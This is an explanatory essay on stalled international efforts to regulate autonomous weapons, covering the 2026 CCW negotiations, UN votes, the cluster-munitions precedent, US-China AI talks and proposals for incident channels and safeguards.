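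The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The report covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. It would probably not cover a drone whose Ukrainian pilot marks a tank and lets software fly the last stretch, because the pilot has made both decisions. It would cover a drone that searches a valley for anything resembling a tank.

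The report recommends that governments keep such weapons under responsible human command and limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Armies should also be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Staff who guarded against this bias might have questioned the target list that included the school in Minab. These rules are sensible, but the report gives no figures for any of the limits.

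The report contains no new ban either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, complained that the experts had mostly restated that law's general principles. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users can't predict. It said a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

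### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can't impose a weapons treaty, but it decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control and can't be used in line with humanitarian law, and regulate other autonomous weapons. That autumn the Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, held the first of four annual votes on autonomous weapons.

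| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals barely changed, but the United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against them in 2025 and 2026. On 29 October 2026, the only other countries to vote against were Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained.

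The resolutions also became more demanding. The first asked for little more than a report from the Secretary-General, whereas the one in 2026 called on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. Although 163 governments voted for the latest resolution, the number that had said they wanted a binding treaty was closer to 100.

### One objection is enough

CCW members decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal by objecting. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent.

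A large majority therefore matters much less than it seems to. If each of the 128 members had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real governments watch one another, and a small country will rarely stand alone against everybody else, but Russia and the United States are powerful enough to do so.

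The rule also covers procedure, so an unwilling government can raise many objections before talks reach the main subject. Its defenders reply that rules on autonomous weapons are of little use without the countries that build these weapons. Japan's government argued in 2024 that states with advanced technology had to take part. It is reasonable for Japan to worry about a treaty that would bind it but not its neighbours Russia, China and North Korea.

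### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so CCW members had to choose a new one at their Review Conference in Geneva, which they hold about every five years. Support for a treaty had grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reports that by August more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate.

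Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted more time and a non-binding text.

| Proposal | What governments would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
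|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Text of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu, puts the figure at about 100 and says that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

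By Thursday evening, most of the important words in Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they haven't agreed on. Magnus Løvold describes the remaining hours in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his verdict is predictable, but his account of the bargaining is the most detailed.

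On Friday, supporters of a treaty first offered to negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they proposed negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the text no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The members adopted the result before dawn on Saturday 21 November.

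The expert group's mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding its legal form in advance. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how governments can put that law into practice. The experts must also consider whether the law needs developing. They will report in 2028 and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it.

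Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The experts previously had to draft elements of a text and now have to write the text itself, which is some progress. But they missed Guterres's deadline (Mills, 2026, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*). That article's title is too optimistic, because nothing in the mandate guarantees a binding treaty in 2028.

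The experts will meet for ten days in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, at an estimated cost of $348,700.

### What the reluctant governments say

The conference's final document doesn't name the countries that objected or give their reasons. That information has to come from working papers, earlier statements and what diplomats told reporters.

The United States gave the fullest explanation, in a paper of 4 November. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomous functions might reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown new legal limits were necessary. The point about revision is fair, since experts who wrote a technical definition in 2018 would probably want to change it today. But it is less persuasive against a rule based on purpose,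 such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and a non-binding text is also easier to ignore.

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow that would let them accept any negotiations. For years Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. In October 2025 a Russian diplomat reaffirmed his country's "unwavering commitment" to the CCW (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). That commitment is consistent with blocking a protocol there, because Russia would have no veto in most of the other forums where supporters might take the subject next.

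Israel has likewise said that existing law is enough and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. India voted against the 2023 resolution, arguing that a binding treaty was premature and that a second forum would weaken the CCW. China favours a ban in principle, but its definition would exclude most real weapons. Ukraine's reasons are harder to establish, but it relies on drones for its survival and so has an interest in how any text defines them.

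Britain was also cautious. It did not back the call that 50 states made in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

Russia and the United States cared a great deal about a protocol that would not bind them unless they joined it, because a treaty with a hundred members can make a weapon disreputable. Allies may refuse to host the weapon, suppliers may stop selling parts for it, and lawyers may cite the treaty against countries outside it. Both governments had experienced this before.

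### The Oslo process

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and go on killing farmers and children for years. CCW members discussed cluster munitions without agreeing to ban them, and in November 2006 their Review Conference again refused to negotiate a treaty. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo.

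In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. They had all accepted this aim before the negotiations began, so nobody came to prevent an agreement. They could vote on the text if they could not all agree. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring cluster munitions. The treaty took effect in 2010, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

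By the end of 2023 the members had kept their main promise and destroyed all their declared stocks, almost 1.5 million munitions holding 179 million bomblets. The treaty also had some influence on outsiders. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016 and cited the political climate as one reason.

That influence did not last once a large war began. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine its own. None of the three had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so none of them broke it. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave, because it feared a Russian attack. In July 2026 a draft text for the convention's review conference acknowledged the withdrawal and the new use and transfers. Another draft credits the convention with strengthening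 multilateralism, which is much harder to check than the number of bombs destroyed.

Some campaigners now want a similar process for autonomous weapons, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Around a hundred governments are willing, more than twice as many as Norway started with. They could probably write a treaty within two years, and it could include the bans the ICRC wants.

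Such a treaty would be harder to verify than the cluster munitions ban, because counting bombs is easier than checking a drone's software. Most of the countries likely to use autonomous weapons in a major war would also not join. The treaty could still restrict exports and keep the weapons from many smaller armies, but it could do little about a war between great powers.

The General Assembly offers a route between Oslo and the CCW. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has never joined, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The Assembly could bypass a Russian veto in the CCW in the same way, but it could not make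 Russia join the resulting treaty.

Supporters of strong treaties have used the veto too. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments opposed it, mainly because they thought it would legitimize newer ones, and the conference dropped it. Those governments already had a stronger treaty to protect. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons may have to decide in 2028 whether to block a weak agreement, and they would have no other treaty to fall back on.

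### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to it the previous November. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China complained of American restrictions on its AI industry and said the UN should be the main place for making rules. The two governments did not hold a second meeting that year.

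On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included the point. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The presidents could agree partly because neither had to give up a weapon or show anyone his command system. The sentence they agreed on also doesn't define control, so a president who had five minutes to approve a software recommendation would still be complying with it.

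Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. China's statement after that summit, that AI "must be kept under human control", is vaguer than the 2024 sentence, which named a decision that a person must make. The new statement sounds stronger because it applies to all AI, but a government could claim to be following it while building almost anything.

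The two governments promised to hold the dialogue by November. It is unclear whether they had done so by early December. Even if they had, the Geneva meeting shows that a first session may not lead to another.

The two sides have also reportedly reached an understanding that people will stay involved in military decisions. If they published it and meant it, it would go further than anything else they have agreed, because it would cover conventional weapons. But "involved" is vague enough that it could cover an officer who launched a swarm of drones the day before.

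### Do hotlines and incident rules count as arms control?

Erica Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The Cold War is a good test of whether that distinction matters.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. The link carried typed messages, which gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding than a phone call.

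In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, not to join the war. Without that message, Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean might have thought the United States was entering the war. Even so, both countries kept adding missiles for years afterwards.

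In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and occasionally collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned mock attacks in which they aimed guns or missiles at its ships. Each navy had to give warning of dangerous exercises, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints in private. Dangerous encounters became much rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over where foreign navies could sail.

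The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called this agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in 1985, so not everyone defines arms control as Lonergan does. The agreement restricted what crews could do with their weapons in peacetime, but it did not limit ships or missiles, and the Soviet navy kept growing.

Lonergan's label of confidence-building fits the dialogue and the channel, but it fits the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons less well. A promise that only people will decide to use these weapons is a limit on use, even though it is political and nobody can check it. The reported understanding on military decisions would be another such limit. The two governments seem to have a little arms control, in its weakest form, alongside some confidence-building.

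A communication channel can be useful without being arms control, provided both sides use it. China's record on this is poor. In August 2022 it cancelled military talks, including those on safety at sea, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have argued that safety rules encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast. If they see an AI channel the same way, they may close it in the kind of crisis it was designed for.

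AI incidents are also harder to report than collisions. When two destroyers collide, both crews know at once. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign power station, the agent's owners may take days to find out, and the victim may not believe it was an accident. A government that admits to an accident reveals something about how its systems fail. The navies had a list of forbidden manoeuvres to discuss every year, and the AI channel would need something similar, starting with a definition of an incident.

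### Safeguards and the Manchester Compact

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting the 1972 agreement to AI. Their "autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near those of another country. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas. These rules would suit the Taiwan Strait fairly well, because each side could see whether the other's drones were following them.

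Other proposals copy the safeguards around nuclear weapons. In 1962 the United States publicly described the coded locks it was fitting to some of its bombs, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them too. An AI-guided weapon could have a similar lock that opened only after two officers entered a code. A government could fit these locks without a treaty and would benefit even if its rival didn't use them. Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, have urged every nuclear state to review its protections against accidental launch, including by hackers. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

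Britain has the newest plan. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

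The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so Burnham would be dealing with most of the governments that matter, in a much smaller group than the CCW. Like the CCW, however, the G20 normally needs every member's consent to issue a joint statement, and its statements are not binding. Most of the compact's subjects concern AI in general, which may make it easier for military leaders to accept. Disclosing incidents could be its most useful part, if it gave other countries something like the channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on. A general promise of human control would add little to what China has already said, unless the compact named the decisions that a person must make.
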